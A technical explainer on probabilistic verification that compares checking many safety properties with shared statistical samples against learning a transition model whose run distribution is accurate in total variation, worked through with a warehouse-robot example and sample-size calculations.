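# Verifying many safety properties: one learned world model or a separate statistical check for each

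## Properties, samples and transition models

Probabilistic verification is the branch of computer science that checks whether systems with random behaviour meet stated requirements. An engineer may want to know how likely a warehouse robot is to hit a shelf in its next ten moves, or how likely it is to reach a charging point in that time. If the engineer knows the probability of every move the robot might make, a program can compute both answers. Engineers seldom know these probabilities for a real machine, so they have to make estimates from observations of it.

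Engineers can use what they observe in two ways. One is to record many runs and count the fraction that meet each requirement. The other is to use the records to estimate how the robot moves from each situation to the next, then compute every requirement's probability from the resulting model. AI researchers often call such a model a world model. One model can serve thousands of requirements, but how much data it needs depends on the guarantee the engineer wants. It may need far less data to be good enough for any one requirement than to be good enough for all of them at once.

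### States, policies and runs

A Markov chain consists of a set of states and, for each state, a probability distribution over the next state. This distribution depends only on the current state, so the state must include anything from the past that affects the future. In a Markov decision process, someone also picks an action in each state, and the state and action together determine the distribution over the next state. S is the number of states and A is the number of actions.

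*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) uses a children's board game called Orchard as its example. The players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. Each throw of the die determines whether a player takes a particular fruit, takes any fruit they choose, or moves the raven one step closer. The probabilities in the model come from the die, and the actions are the players' choices of fruit. A policy is a rule that settles every such choice, for instance "always pick from the fullest tree". Once the players fix a policy, chance enters only through the die, and the decision process becomes a Markov chain. Although the game is simple, it has around 22,500 states.

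A run is the sequence of states (and actions) that the system passes through, and H is the number of steps in it. A property is a yes-or-no condition on a run, such as "no collision within ten steps", and the goal is to estimate the probability that a run satisfies it. A transition model is a table that gives, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. An estimate has error ε and failure probability δ if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is within ε of the truth. Computer scientists call this a "probably approximately correct" guarantee.

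### From a known model to a probability

When the transition model is known, the probability of reaching a goal by a deadline can be computed with a recursion that works backwards from the deadline. *Tensor Probabilistic Model Checking of Finite-Horizon Markov Chains* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with professors answering a scheduling poll. Each professor is Away from the inbox, Doodling (filling in the poll) or Done. The paper leaves the probabilities as symbols, so the numbers here are only illustrative. At each step, a professor who is Away notices the poll and starts Doodling with probability 0.5. A professor who is Doodling finishes with probability 0.8, and otherwise is interrupted and becomes Away again. A professor who is Done stays Done. We want the probability that a professor who starts Away is Done within three steps.

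Write xₙ(s) for the probability of reaching Done within n steps from state s. With no steps left, x₀ is 1 for Done and 0 for the other states. For Away and Doodling, each extra step means averaging over the possible next states s′, weighted by the transition probabilities P:

xₙ₊₁(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · xₙ(s′)

| Steps left | Away | Doodling | Done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 | 1 |
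| 2 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88 | 1 |

The answer is 0.6. The same calculation works for a safety property, since the probability of no collision within ten steps is one minus the probability of reaching a collision state in that time. Conditions about the order of events need a larger set of states that also record how much of the condition the run has met. If there is no deadline, a system of linear equations replaces the recursion, as *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) sets out.

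The recursion can take a lot of computation. A meeting of twelve professors has 3¹², or 531,441, joint states, so Li and colleagues run the recursion on graphics processors. But it requires no new observations of the system, so anyone who has the right model can check another property with only some additional computing time.

### Estimating a probability from runs

Without a model, one can sample. Statistical model checking estimates a property's probability from the fraction of sampled runs that satisfy it, with a stated error and confidence. The standard tool for the error is Hoeffding's inequality. In words, the fraction seen in a sample is very unlikely to be far from the true probability, and the chance of a large gap shrinks exponentially with the size of the sample. In symbols, if p is the true probability and p̂ is the fraction among k independent runs, then

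P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2kε²).

Setting the right-hand side to at most δ and solving for k gives the number of runs that suffices:

k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) traces this version of the formula, for yes-or-no outcomes, to a 1959 result by Okamoto. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, it requires 150 runs. Cutting δ to 0.01 raises that only to 265, whereas halving ε quadruples the number of runs. The required number of runs does not depend on how many states the system has.

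The formula assumes that the user fixes k in advance. This assumption fails if the user computes an interval after every batch of data, using the whole of δ each time, and stops as soon as the interval looks narrow enough. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, found this mistake in most earlier work on decision processes with unknown probabilities, where it invalidates the proofs of correctness.

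With several properties there are several chances to be wrong. The union bound says that the chance that any of N statements fails is at most the sum of their separate chances of failing:

P(E₁ or E₂ or … or E_N) ≤ P(E₁) + P(E₂) + … + P(E_N).

Suppose twenty estimates each fail with probability 0.05. The probability that at least one fails is about 0.64 if they fail independently and 0.05 if they always fail together. The union bound gives an upper limit of 1 in both cases, which is true but uninformative. If each estimate is instead held to a failure probability of 0.05/20 = 0.0025, the probability that any of them fails is at most 0.05, however the errors depend on one another. This increases the required sample size only modestly, because the sample size grows with the logarithm of 1/δ.

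*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) combines Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound in a lemma about a finite list of quantities. The list must be independent of the data, because someone who looks at the sample first can pick the quantities for which it happens to give misleading estimates.

### One property at a time, or all of them at once

A pointwise guarantee means that, for each property φ fixed in advance, the estimate for φ is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. A uniform guarantee means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimates for all properties in the family are within ε of the truth at the same time. The union bound turns a pointwise guarantee into a uniform one when the family is a short list. If the family contains every conceivable condition on a run, a uniform guarantee requires a way to measure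 how far apart two whole distributions are.

Total variation distance does this. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions P and Q give to any one event, and for discrete distributions it equals half the sum of the absolute differences, as *The More, the Merrier* (2013) states:

TV(P, Q) = max over events E of |P(E) − Q(E)| = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

Here x ranges over runs, and a property is an event, the set of runs that satisfy it. So if a model's distribution over runs is within ε of the true one in total variation, the probability it gives each property is within ε of the true probability. If the distance is greater than ε, the model is off by more than ε on at least one property. The same distance bounds the error in the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, which is why *How Does Independence Help Generalization?* (2022) uses it to measure how well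 an algorithm has learned a distribution.

The professor's chain shows how different the two guarantees can be. Suppose a learned model has the probability of noticing the poll as 0.4 instead of 0.5, and the probability of finishing as 0.9375 instead of 0.8. Both entries are clearly wrong. Yet the recursion on this model gives exactly 0.6 for "Done within three steps", because the two errors cancel. All the possible three-step runs from Away tell a different story:

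| Next three states | True probability | In the learned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away, Away, Away | 0.125 | 0.216 | +0.091 |
| Away, Away, Doodling | 0.125 | 0.144 | +0.019 |
| Away, Doodling, Away | 0.050 | 0.015 | −0.035 |
| Away, Doodling, Done | 0.200 | 0.225 | +0.025 |
| Doodling, Away, Away | 0.050 | 0.015 | −0.035 |
| Doodling, Away, Doodling | 0.050 | 0.010 | −0.040 |
| Doodling, Done, Done | 0.400 | 0.375 | −0.025 |

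The absolute differences add up to 0.27, so the total variation distance is 0.135. The event that attains it consists of the three rows with a plus sign, in which the professor misses the poll at the first step and is not interrupted later. Its true probability is 0.45, but the model assigns it 0.585. A user is unlikely to ask about this event, and one who only asks about being Done within three steps would not notice the error.

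### Three ways to spend samples

An engineer with N properties to check can draw fresh samples, meaning a new set of runs for each property. This is wasteful, since a run drawn to test for collisions could also be used to check whether the robot reached its charger. But the engineer can use earlier results to choose the next property, because the new runs are independent of that choice.

An engineer can draw one set of runs and check each run against all N properties, which avoids the waste of drawing separate runs for each property. The resulting errors are correlated, but the union bound still holds. The list of properties has to be fixed before anyone looks at the data.

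The remaining option is to learn a transition model with a uniform guarantee that its distribution over runs is within ε of the true one in total variation. The guarantee covers every property, including those specified after the model is learned. This requires much more than just learning a model. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) describes model-based statistical model checking as building a model by estimating all the transition probabilities. A handful of runs is enough to do this, but having the estimates doesn't establish which of the model's answers can be trusted.

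A die with 100 equally likely faces illustrates the gap. Suppose we roll it 100 times and use the observed frequencies as the learned model. For an event fixed beforehand, such as "an even number", the model's probability will be within 0.1 of the true one about 96 times in 100. But on average about 37 faces will never have come up. The true probability of rolling one of those missing faces is therefore about 0.37, while its probability in the model is zero. For an event fixed in advance, overestimates on some faces offset underestimates on others. The total variation distance is the largest error over all events, which occurs where the errors on individual faces all have the same sign and so none cancel.

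Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for whole decision processes. They estimate a transition table from samples, then use it to compute the expected reward of one fixed policy, with later rewards counting for less. If the required accuracy and the effective length of the process stay constant while the number of states, S, grows, this can take S times fewer samples than learning the table itself. With so few samples, the table is a poor copy of the real system, but the expected reward computed from it is accurate. An accurate answer from a learned model therefore does not show that the whole model is accurate.

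### What counts as one sample

Comparisons between statistical checking and model learning easily go wrong because researchers in the two fields count samples in different units. Those who work on statistical model checking count runs, while reinforcement learning theorists often count single transitions, or queries to a simulator that can start in any state. Kueffner and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access: sampling any state-action pair directly, sampling runs from the initial state with the option to reset, and using a fixed batch of past data.

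A simulator that can be queried from any state can always replace a system that only produces runs, because H queries in sequence make a run of H steps. But runs can't efficiently replace queries about rarely visited states. If the system visits a state in one run out of a thousand, observing what happens next in that state twenty times takes twenty simulator queries but about 20,000 runs. Converting "n samples per state" into a number of runs therefore requires knowing how often the system visits each state. Rarely visited states also affect the distribution over runs less, so an engineer who has only runs may not need to know them as well.

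Budde and colleagues note that ordinary statistical model checking needs a constant amount of memory regardless of the system's size, whereas the memory needed for a learned model grows with the square of the number of states.

### The warehouse robot

An imaginary warehouse robot can serve as the example for comparing the two approaches. The robot follows a fixed policy, so a Markov chain can describe its movements without representing actions separately. The chain has S = 100 states, each of which combines a position on the floor with a condition such as "loaded" or "stopped after a collision". Every run starts at the same dock and lasts H = 10 steps, and the transition probabilities are unknown but the same at every step. The transition model is a table of 100 rows with 100 entries each. The properties are conditions on a ten-step run, such as no collision, arrival at the charging point,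 and no entry into the loading bay with a load on board. The safety team can add any number of others.

The team wants to estimate every probability to within ε = 0.05 and sets δ = 0.05. If the guarantee is pointwise, δ limits the chance of error for each property separately, so a list of 1,000 properties could contain up to fifty wrong answers on average. A uniform guarantee limits the chance of any wrong answer in the whole list to 5%.

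## The cost of checking properties one by one

Suppose the robot's safety team starts with a single property, no collision within ten steps. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the number of runs that Hoeffding's inequality requires is

k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) = ln(40) / 0.005 ≈ 737.8,

so 738 runs are enough.

To cover N properties at once, the team can apply the union bound and put δ/N in place of δ, which gives

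k ≥ ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²).

For 1,000 properties this is ln(40,000)/0.005, or about 2,120 runs. The team can use the same runs to check every property. If it draws fresh runs for each one, it needs about 2.1 million in total.

| Properties | Shared runs | Fresh runs for each property |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 738 | 738 |
| 10 | 1,199 | 11,990 |
| 100 | 1,659 | 165,900 |
| 1,000 | 2,120 | 2.1 million |
| 1,000,000 | 3,501 | 3.5 billion |

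With shared runs, checking ten times as many properties requires only about 460 more runs, and that increase is due entirely to the union bound. The linear growth in the last column comes from resampling for each property. For a pointwise guarantee, 738 shared runs would be enough for all 1,000 properties, and the uniform guarantee requires less than three times as many.

The properties need not be independent. If the 1,000 estimates were independent, the team could save only about five of the 2,120 runs. When properties overlap strongly, the formula can require more runs than necessary. For example, 1,000 wordings of the same condition need only 738 runs.

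The number of runs needed to check N properties is still independent of S, the number of states. Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015), in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, compare this to opinion polling, where the sample size needed does not depend on the size of the population. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, analysed a Markov chain with 17 billion states using samples of 100 and 1,000 runs. The length of a run affects only the work needed to simulate it. For example, 2,120 runs of the robot contain 21,200 transitions. A learned model does need more data as S grows, which is why there is a crossover between the two approaches.

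Hoeffding's formula is simple but somewhat overestimates the number of runs needed. In a 2024 survey of methods, Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval instead, which uses the exact binomial distribution of the number of successes. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, it cuts the requirement from 18,445 runs to at most 9,701. For the robot, it would cut 738 runs to about 400 and 2,120 to about 1,650. The number of runs still grows logarithmically with N.

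### When properties cannot share runs

Two properties can share runs if both are conditions on the same kind of run: the same policy, the same starting state and the same transition probabilities. If the properties require M different set-ups, the team needs a separate set of runs for each, and the total becomes

M × ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²),

where N still counts all the properties. Checking fifty properties under each of twenty policies, for example, takes 20 × 2,120 = 42,400 runs.

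Separate checks are hardest when the policy can vary. Each policy induces its own distribution over runs, as Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) note in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*. Runs under a cautious policy may include none of the actions that a faster policy would take. Estimating the worst collision probability under any policy is even harder. With two actions in each of 100 states, there are 2¹⁰⁰ policies that always choose the same action in the same state, which is too many to sample one by one.

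Budde and colleagues point out in their 2024 survey that a statistical model checker would also have to run a separate analysis for each starting state. Runs from the dock that pass through the loading bay do contain runs from the loading bay, but these are shorter and there may be few of them. When the transition model is known, the backward recursion gives the answer for every starting state in one calculation.

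Statistical checking can require especially many samples for nested properties, such as "within ten steps the robot reaches a state from which it would reach the charger with probability at least 0.9". To judge a single run, a sampler may have to estimate another probability at each state along it. Younes, Kwiatkowska and colleagues avoid this in *Numerical vs. Statistical Probabilistic Model Checking* by computing the inner probabilities numerically for all states and sampling only the outer condition. Their method needs the transition model for the inner step, so a team that has only runs cannot use it.

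Different run lengths are less of an obstacle, because a ten-step run contains a five-step run. The team can draw runs as long as the longest property requires and use the beginnings for the rest. This adds steps to some runs but requires no extra sets of runs. Properties with no deadline are harder to check, because the sampler needs a rule for when to stop a run. Suppose the robot keeps moving between two states and has not reached the charger. It may be stuck there for good, or there may be a rare exit it has not yet taken. No number of finite runs can settle which is true without more information about the system. Daca and colleagues use a lower limit on the probability of any transition that can occur. If that limit is 0.01 and the robot has left each of the two states 500 times without escaping, the chance of having missed an exit from a given state is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

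Importance sampling also makes it harder to share runs between properties. It changes the transition probabilities so that a rare failure happens more often, then weights each run to correct for the change. A scheme that makes collisions common may produce few useful runs about battery failures, so each type of failure may need its own scheme. The correction also requires knowing the original probabilities, so the most direct version of the technique can't be used on a system where they are unknown. Jegourel, Sun and Dong (2018), in *On the Sequential Massart Algorithm for Statistical Model Checking*, note that rare-event methods need either full knowledge of the system's distribution or an accurate score for how close a run is to failure, and that the error bounds of these methods are only approximate.

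### Rare failures

An error of 0.05 is too large to check that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 runs. Setting ε = 0.0001 in Hoeffding's formula requires about 184 million runs for a single property. The team needs far fewer if it wants only an upper limit on the failure probability and no failure occurs in the sample.

If a failure has probability p or more, the chance of seeing none in k runs is at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which is no more than e^(−pk). For N properties, the team requires this to be at most δ/N, which gives

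k ≥ ln(N/δ) / p.

With p = 0.0001 and δ = 0.05, checking one property takes about 30,000 runs, and checking 1,000 takes about 99,000. The number of runs again grows logarithmically with the number of properties N, but it is proportional to 1/p.

The team can use fewer runs by testing "any of the 1,000 failures happens" as a single property. If 30,000 runs contain none of the failures, the combined probability is below 0.0001 with 95% confidence, and no individual failure can be more likely than the combination. The team needs the larger figure of 99,000 runs if it wants a separate verdict on each failure, so that it can still bound the probability of a collision when a battery has died in one of the runs.

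Both counts limit the chance of passing an unsafe system, but neither ensures that a safe one will pass. Suppose a failure's true probability is 0.00001, ten times below the limit. A sample of 99,000 runs has only about a 37% chance of containing no such failure. If all 1,000 failures were that rare, the team would on average certify about 370 of them. To certify most of the others, it would have to plan a larger sample and a test that allows a few failures.

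### Stopping early

Hoeffding's formula allows for the worst case, a probability near 1/2, where outcomes vary most from run to run. The Massart bound is sharper because it takes the true probability into account. Jegourel, Sun and Dong (2017), in *Sequential Schemes for Frequentist Estimation of Properties in Statistical Model Checking*, compare the two for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. If the true probability is 0.05, the Massart bound requires 3,283 runs, while Hoeffding's formula requires 18,445. They also give a version for relative error, which requires about 7.6 million runs to estimate a failure probability of 0.0001 to within 10% of its value.

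The Massart bound depends on the unknown probability being estimated. Chen's rule instead uses the running estimate in a Massart-type formula and stops sampling once the sample reaches the size the formula requires. *Exact Methods for Multistage Estimation of a Binomial Proportion* (2013) derives a related rule, which checks confidence intervals based on Massart's inequality at a limited number of stages. According to the 2024 survey, Chen's rule achieves the stated confidence level in numerical tests, but this has not been proved for probabilities near 1/2.

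The algorithm that Jegourel and colleagues set out in 2018 is more cautious:

1. Set aside part of δ, called α, for a preliminary confidence interval.
2. After each run, recompute the interval and take the value in it that is closest to 1/2.
3. Put that value into the Massart bound, with δ − α as the failure probability, to get a required number of runs. Never let this exceed the number from Hoeffding's formula.
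4. Stop when the number of runs so far reaches the requirement.

The theorem behind the algorithm applies to a fixed number of runs, but the algorithm checks after every run. A two-step version fixes this mismatch. The team draws a preliminary sample of fixed size, uses the resulting interval to choose the size of the main sample, and then estimates the probability from fresh runs. Budde and colleagues consider such two-step methods sound, meaning that they deliver the promised confidence whatever the true probability.

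Many tools skip such precautions and stop sampling as soon as a recomputed interval is narrow enough. The survey tested this on 44 benchmark problems about expected rewards. The intervals should have contained the true value 95% of the time, but in the worst case the figure was only 72%. Of the ten tools that could choose the sample size for estimating a probability, only two used a sound method by default, which was Hoeffding's formula in both cases.

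Early stopping also saves fewer runs when properties share them. Sampling has to continue until the slowest property is finished, and if one of the 1,000 has a probability near 1/2, it will need nearly the full number of runs. Those runs are then enough for the other 999 as well. Early stopping helps most when each property needs its own runs, or when every probability is close to 0 or 1.

The team can save more runs if it only needs to know whether a probability is above or below a limit. Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which Younes and colleagues use, compares two hypotheses after every run. Suppose the limit on collisions is 0.1 and the team accepts either answer if the true probability is between 0.05 and 0.15. The test divides the likelihood of the results at a collision probability of 0.05 by their likelihood at 0.15. Each clean run multiplies this ratio by 0.95/0.85, and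 each collision divides it by three. With a 5% chance of error in each direction, the team accepts the lower value when the ratio reaches 19 and the higher value when it falls to 1/19. A robot with no collisions passes after 27 runs. If this is one of 1,000 properties and each gets a thousandth of the error allowance, the robot passes after 90 runs. Each collision adds about ten to the number of clean runs needed.

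### Bonferroni's correction and Holm's

Dividing δ equally among the properties is called Bonferroni's correction. Model learning also uses this correction. Meggendorfer and colleagues describe the standard practice of dividing δ equally among all the transition probabilities in a model. In 1979, Sture Holm published an improvement for yes-or-no tests, such as whether each failure probability is below its limit.

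Holm's method uses a p-value for each property, which here is the largest chance of seeing a record at least this good if the failure probability were at or above the limit. The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with δ/N, the next with δ/(N − 1), and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. Every property before that point passes. The chance of passing at least one property wrongly is still at most δ, even when the results depend on one another, and every property that passes under Bonferroni's correction also passes under Holm's.

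The gain from Holm's method depends on how much the p-values differ. Suppose the limit is 0.001 for 900 of the robot's failures and 0.0001 for the other 100, and none occurs in the sample. Bonferroni's correction requires about 99,000 runs to certify the stricter group. With Holm's method, the 900 easier properties pass first, so the first of the remaining 100 is tested at a threshold of δ/100, and about 76,000 runs are enough. If all 1,000 limits were 0.0001, the p-values would be equal and Holm's method would save no runs.

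Neither correction fundamentally changes how much sampling is needed, because improving on the even split could at most reduce the robot team's shared runs from 2,120 to 738. For some families of properties, we can avoid splitting δ. Budde and colleagues (2025) use an inequality that covers every threshold on one measured quantity at once, such as "finished within t steps" for all t.

### Tools that check many properties on the same runs

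Some software already shares runs routinely. MultiVeStA is a statistical model checker that attaches to an existing simulator. Its query language, MultiQuaTEx, lets a user request many quantities in one query. In *Automated and Distributed Statistical Analysis of Economic Agent-Based Models*, Vandin, Giachini and colleagues (2021) used it on a simulated economy of households, firms and banks. They requested the average unemployment rate and the average number of bankruptcies in each of 400 quarters, for a total of 800 quantities. MultiVeStA estimated all of them from the same set of at most 378 simulations.

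It ran the simulations in blocks of 42. After each block, it computed a confidence interval for every quantity that was still too uncertain and dropped the quantities whose intervals were narrow enough. It also ended later simulations at the last quarter that still had a quantity to estimate. This matters when simulations are slow. The analysis took about 16 hours on twenty processor cores and would have taken 15 days on one.

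The 800 intervals have only a pointwise guarantee. Each has a nominal confidence of 97.5%, so on average about twenty would miss their true values. Dividing the failure probability by 800 would give a uniform guarantee, but would require about 3.5 times as many simulations, or roughly 1,300, by the usual normal approximation. MultiVeStA also decides when to stop by repeatedly checking ordinary confidence intervals, a practice that fell short in the benchmark tests.

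Researchers still use the tool this way. *Statistical Model Checking of the Island Model* (2026) applies it to a model of economic growth, and the width and confidence the user asks for again determine the number of simulations. *Statistical Model Checking of the Keynes+Schumpeter Model* (2026) stresses that the simulator, the query and the stopping rule are separate components. This separation makes it easy to use a sound alternative for yes-or-no properties. Vandin and colleagues showed that a user can fix the number of simulations by setting the block size and the maximum to the same value. The robot's team could set both to 2,120, ignore the tool's intervals, and rely on Hoeffding's inequality for all 1,000 estimates.

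## The cost of a model accurate for every event

The team's 2,120 shared runs cover only the 1,000 properties on its list. A learned model whose distribution over runs is within 0.05 of the true one in total variation would cover every property. The amount of data needed for that guarantee is easiest to work out for one row of the transition table, which is a distribution over S = 100 possible next states.

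### One row

Let p be the true row and p̂ the frequencies that the team observes in n samples of it. An event is any set of next states, such as "somewhere in the loading bay", and S states form 2^S such sets. The total variation distance is greater than ε exactly when the observed frequency of some event exceeds its true probability by more than ε. (If the frequency of an event is too low, the frequency of its opposite is too high, so it is enough to consider errors in one direction.) For one event, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of such an error to e^(−2nε²). The union bound over all events gives

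P(TV(p̂, p) > ε) ≤ 2^S · e^(−2nε²),

which is at most δ when

n ≥ (S ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²).

Canonne (2020) calls this the "fun" proof in *A short note on learning discrete distributions*. The calculation is the same as for a list of properties checked on shared samples, except that the list now has 2^S entries. With ε = δ = 0.05, the row requires about 14,500 samples. A single event requires 738, so covering about 10³⁰ events takes only about twenty times as many samples as covering one. But the logarithm of 2^S is proportional to S, so the number of samples required now grows with the number of states.

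Weissman and colleagues published a slightly sharper inequality in 2003. *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2019) restates it with 2^S − 2 in place of 2^S, because the estimate is always exact for the empty set and the set of all states. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) still uses it to define a region of plausible distributions around each estimated row.

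In the worst case, no method can do much better than a union bound over all these events, even though they overlap. Canonne gives the optimal number of samples as a constant times (S + ln(1/δ))/ε². The standard argument for the S term starts with S equally likely next states, grouped in pairs. In each pair, one probability goes up by a fraction of order ε and the other goes down by the same amount, and the learner has to determine from samples which one went up. Getting this wrong in a constant fraction of the pairs gives a total variation error of order ε. Getting one pair right takes about 1/ε² samples from that pair, and only about two in every S samples land there, so the learner needs about S/ε² samples.

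The formula's constants are also roughly right. If all 100 next states are equally likely, the average total variation error of the observed frequencies falls to 0.05 only after about 6,300 samples, and the formula gives 14,500, a little over twice that. Rows that put most of their probability on a few next states need fewer samples. *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020) considers distributions with infinitely many possible outcomes, where the number of samples needed has to depend on how the probability is spread rather than on the number of outcomes.

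Estimating each entry of the row accurately is much easier than estimating the row as a whole. Canonne shows that the number of samples needed to estimate every outcome's probability to within ε does not depend on S. Model-based statistical model checking usually aims for this entry-by-entry accuracy, with a confidence interval for each transition. But the errors add up across the row, so if 100 entries are each off by 0.005, half too high and half too low, the total variation error is 0.25. Meggendorfer and colleagues warn that a property's estimated probability can be less accurate than the transition probabilities used to compute it.

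### From one row to ten steps

Applying the same formula to whole runs, with each run treated as a single outcome, would require about 10²² sampled runs, because 100 states and ten steps allow 10²⁰ different runs. Under the Markov assumption, the team can instead estimate a transition matrix of 100 rows with 100 entries each. It then needs to know how errors in the rows affect the distribution over runs.

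Suppose every row of the learned table is within η of the true row in total variation. Then the learned distribution over H-step runs is within Hη of the true one. To prove this, replace the true table with the learned one, one step at a time:

1. Let D_j be the distribution over runs in which the first j steps follow the learned table and the rest follow the true one. D₀ is then the true distribution, and D_H is the learned one.
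2. D_(j−1) and D_j treat every step alike except step j. Before that step, they give each state the same probability. At that step, the two rows they use differ by at most η.
3. After that step, both follow the true table. Applying the same random rule to two distributions cannot increase the distance between them, so D_(j−1) and D_j are at most η apart.
4. Going from D₀ to D_H takes H such changes, and by the triangle inequality the total distance is at most Hη.

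Errors can accumulate this fast. Suppose the robot breaks down with probability 0.005 at each step, and the learned table omits breakdowns. The true probability of a breakdown within ten steps is about 0.049, but the model's estimate is zero.

To get within ε over a whole run, the team can therefore learn each row to within ε/H, which is 0.005. It divides δ among the rows, giving each a failure probability of 0.0005. The number of samples per row is

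n ≥ (S ln 2 + ln(S/δ)) · H² / (2ε²) = (69.3 + 7.6) / 0.00005 ≈ 1.54 million.

All 100 rows together take about 154 million transitions. The 2,120 runs for the list of 1,000 properties contain 21,200.

If the robot can choose among A actions, the table has S × A rows, and the total data needed grows by slightly more than a factor of A. The proof holds for any policy, meaning any way of choosing actions, so the larger table also covers every policy. Separate checks would need new runs for each policy.

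### Which part of the bound is slack

The figure of 1.54 million is reasonable for learning every row to within 0.005. For a row of equally likely next states, even the average error falls to 0.005 only after about 630,000 samples. Most of the excess comes from requiring that much accuracy in every row.

The bound Hη assumes that the errors at all ten steps shift the probability of some event in the same direction. The errors in the breakdown example do this, but those that remain after a large sample mostly don't. They are small and numerous, some too high and some too low, so they partly cancel over several steps.

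The Kullback-Leibler divergence makes it possible to take advantage of this. For an estimated row p̂ and the true row p, it is

KL(p̂ ‖ p) = Σ p̂(s) · ln(p̂(s)/p(s)).

Unlike total variation, KL divergence adds up exactly along a run. The divergence between the two distributions over runs is the sum of the average divergences between the rows used at each step. If no row's divergence exceeds α, the divergence over H steps is at most Hα. By Pinsker's inequality, 2·TV² ≤ KL, so the total variation distance between the distributions over runs is at most √(Hα/2). The team needs this bound to be at most ε = 0.05, so α can be at most 2ε²/H = 0.0005.

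Canonne quotes a bound by Rohit Agrawal on how quickly the divergence of observed frequencies from the true probabilities shrinks. With this α and a failure probability of 0.0005 per row, the bound requires about 286,000 samples per row, or 28.6 million transitions in all. The guarantee still holds for all properties at once, but the number of samples now grows with H instead of H², so about five times fewer are needed here.

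### Rarely visited states

Both totals apply only if the team can start the simulator in any state. If every run has to start at the dock and the robot reaches a particular state in one run out of 10,000, collecting 1.54 million samples for that state would take about 15 billion runs.

Wolfer and Kontorovich (2018), in *Statistical Estimation of Ergodic Markov Chain Kernel over Discrete State Space*, worked out the cost of learning a table from one long run. Their measure of error is the worst row's sum of absolute differences, which is twice its total variation error. If π is the fraction of time the chain spends in its least visited state, the required length of the run is of order

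S / (ε²π),

plus a term that depends on how quickly the chain forgets where it started. They prove that no method can improve on the order of S/(ε²π) in the worst case. Their hard examples contain one state that is both difficult to reach and difficult to estimate, since learning the whole table is at least as hard as learning that row. The fraction π can't be larger than 1/S, so the worst-case cost is at least of order S²/ε².

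These results apply to chains that keep returning to every state. The warehouse robot stays where it is after a collision, so the team has to restart it. Rarely visited states still cause the same difficulty.

When a model is learned from runs, the number of visits to a state is random and may depend on what happened on earlier visits, so the observed transitions are not a simple sample of fixed size. Wolfer and Kontorovich handle this by imagining that a list of next states is drawn in advance for each state, and that each visit uses the next entry on the list. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) applies Weissman's inequality to the first n entries for every possible n, with a union bound over n. The union bound adds only a logarithmic term to the amount of data needed.

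But a uniform guarantee for runs from the dock does not require every row to be accurate. In step 2 of the proof, the distance between D_(j−1) and D_j is at most the average row error over the states the robot may be in, weighted by their probabilities. Adding up the steps gives

TV over runs ≤ Σ v(s) · TV(row s),

where v(s) is the expected number of visits to s in one run. Replacing the steps in the opposite order shows that the visits can be those of the real robot. A state with v(s) = 0.0001 adds at most 0.0001 to the error even if its row is completely wrong. The team could ignore twenty such states and lose at most 0.002 of its allowance of 0.05. It would need their rows only for other questions, such as what happens when a run starts in one of them.

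Kearns and Singh's *Finite-Sample Convergence Rates for Q-Learning and Indirect Algorithms* (1998) also uses the fact that rare states matter little. Its first bound for data gathered along a run grows as the least visited state-action pair becomes rarer, and is infinite if the robot never tries one of the pairs. Kearns and Singh therefore suggest deleting every pair whose frequency is below a threshold and proving the guarantee for the smaller process. The threshold can fall as more data arrive.

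The divergence gives a rough estimate of what the uniform guarantee costs when all the data come from runs. A row with n samples has an average divergence of about S/(2n). In m runs, the team gets about m · v(s) samples of row s, but that row's divergence also counts v(s) times in the total. The two factors cancel, so each row contributes about S/(2m), however rarely the robot visits it. The S rows together contribute S²/(2m), and by Pinsker's inequality the total variation distance is then at most about S/(2√m). For this to be 0.05, the team needs

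m ≈ S² / (4ε²) = 1 million runs,

or 10 million transitions. This is an approximation for the average error in large samples, so it does not carry the 95% confidence of the earlier bounds.

### A rough model can answer one property well

A table estimated from far less data than this is still good enough for any one property fixed in advance. Kearns and Singh proved a result of this kind for reinforcement learning, where the goal is to find a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward. They assumed a simulator where each call returns one random next state for every state and action. For a fixed accuracy and confidence, a number of calls proportional to log S is enough. Each row of the resulting table has S entries, but at most about log S of them are above zero. Kearns and Singh call the table "a terrible approximation to the true transition probabilities", but the best policy computed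 from it performs nearly as well in reality as the best possible policy.

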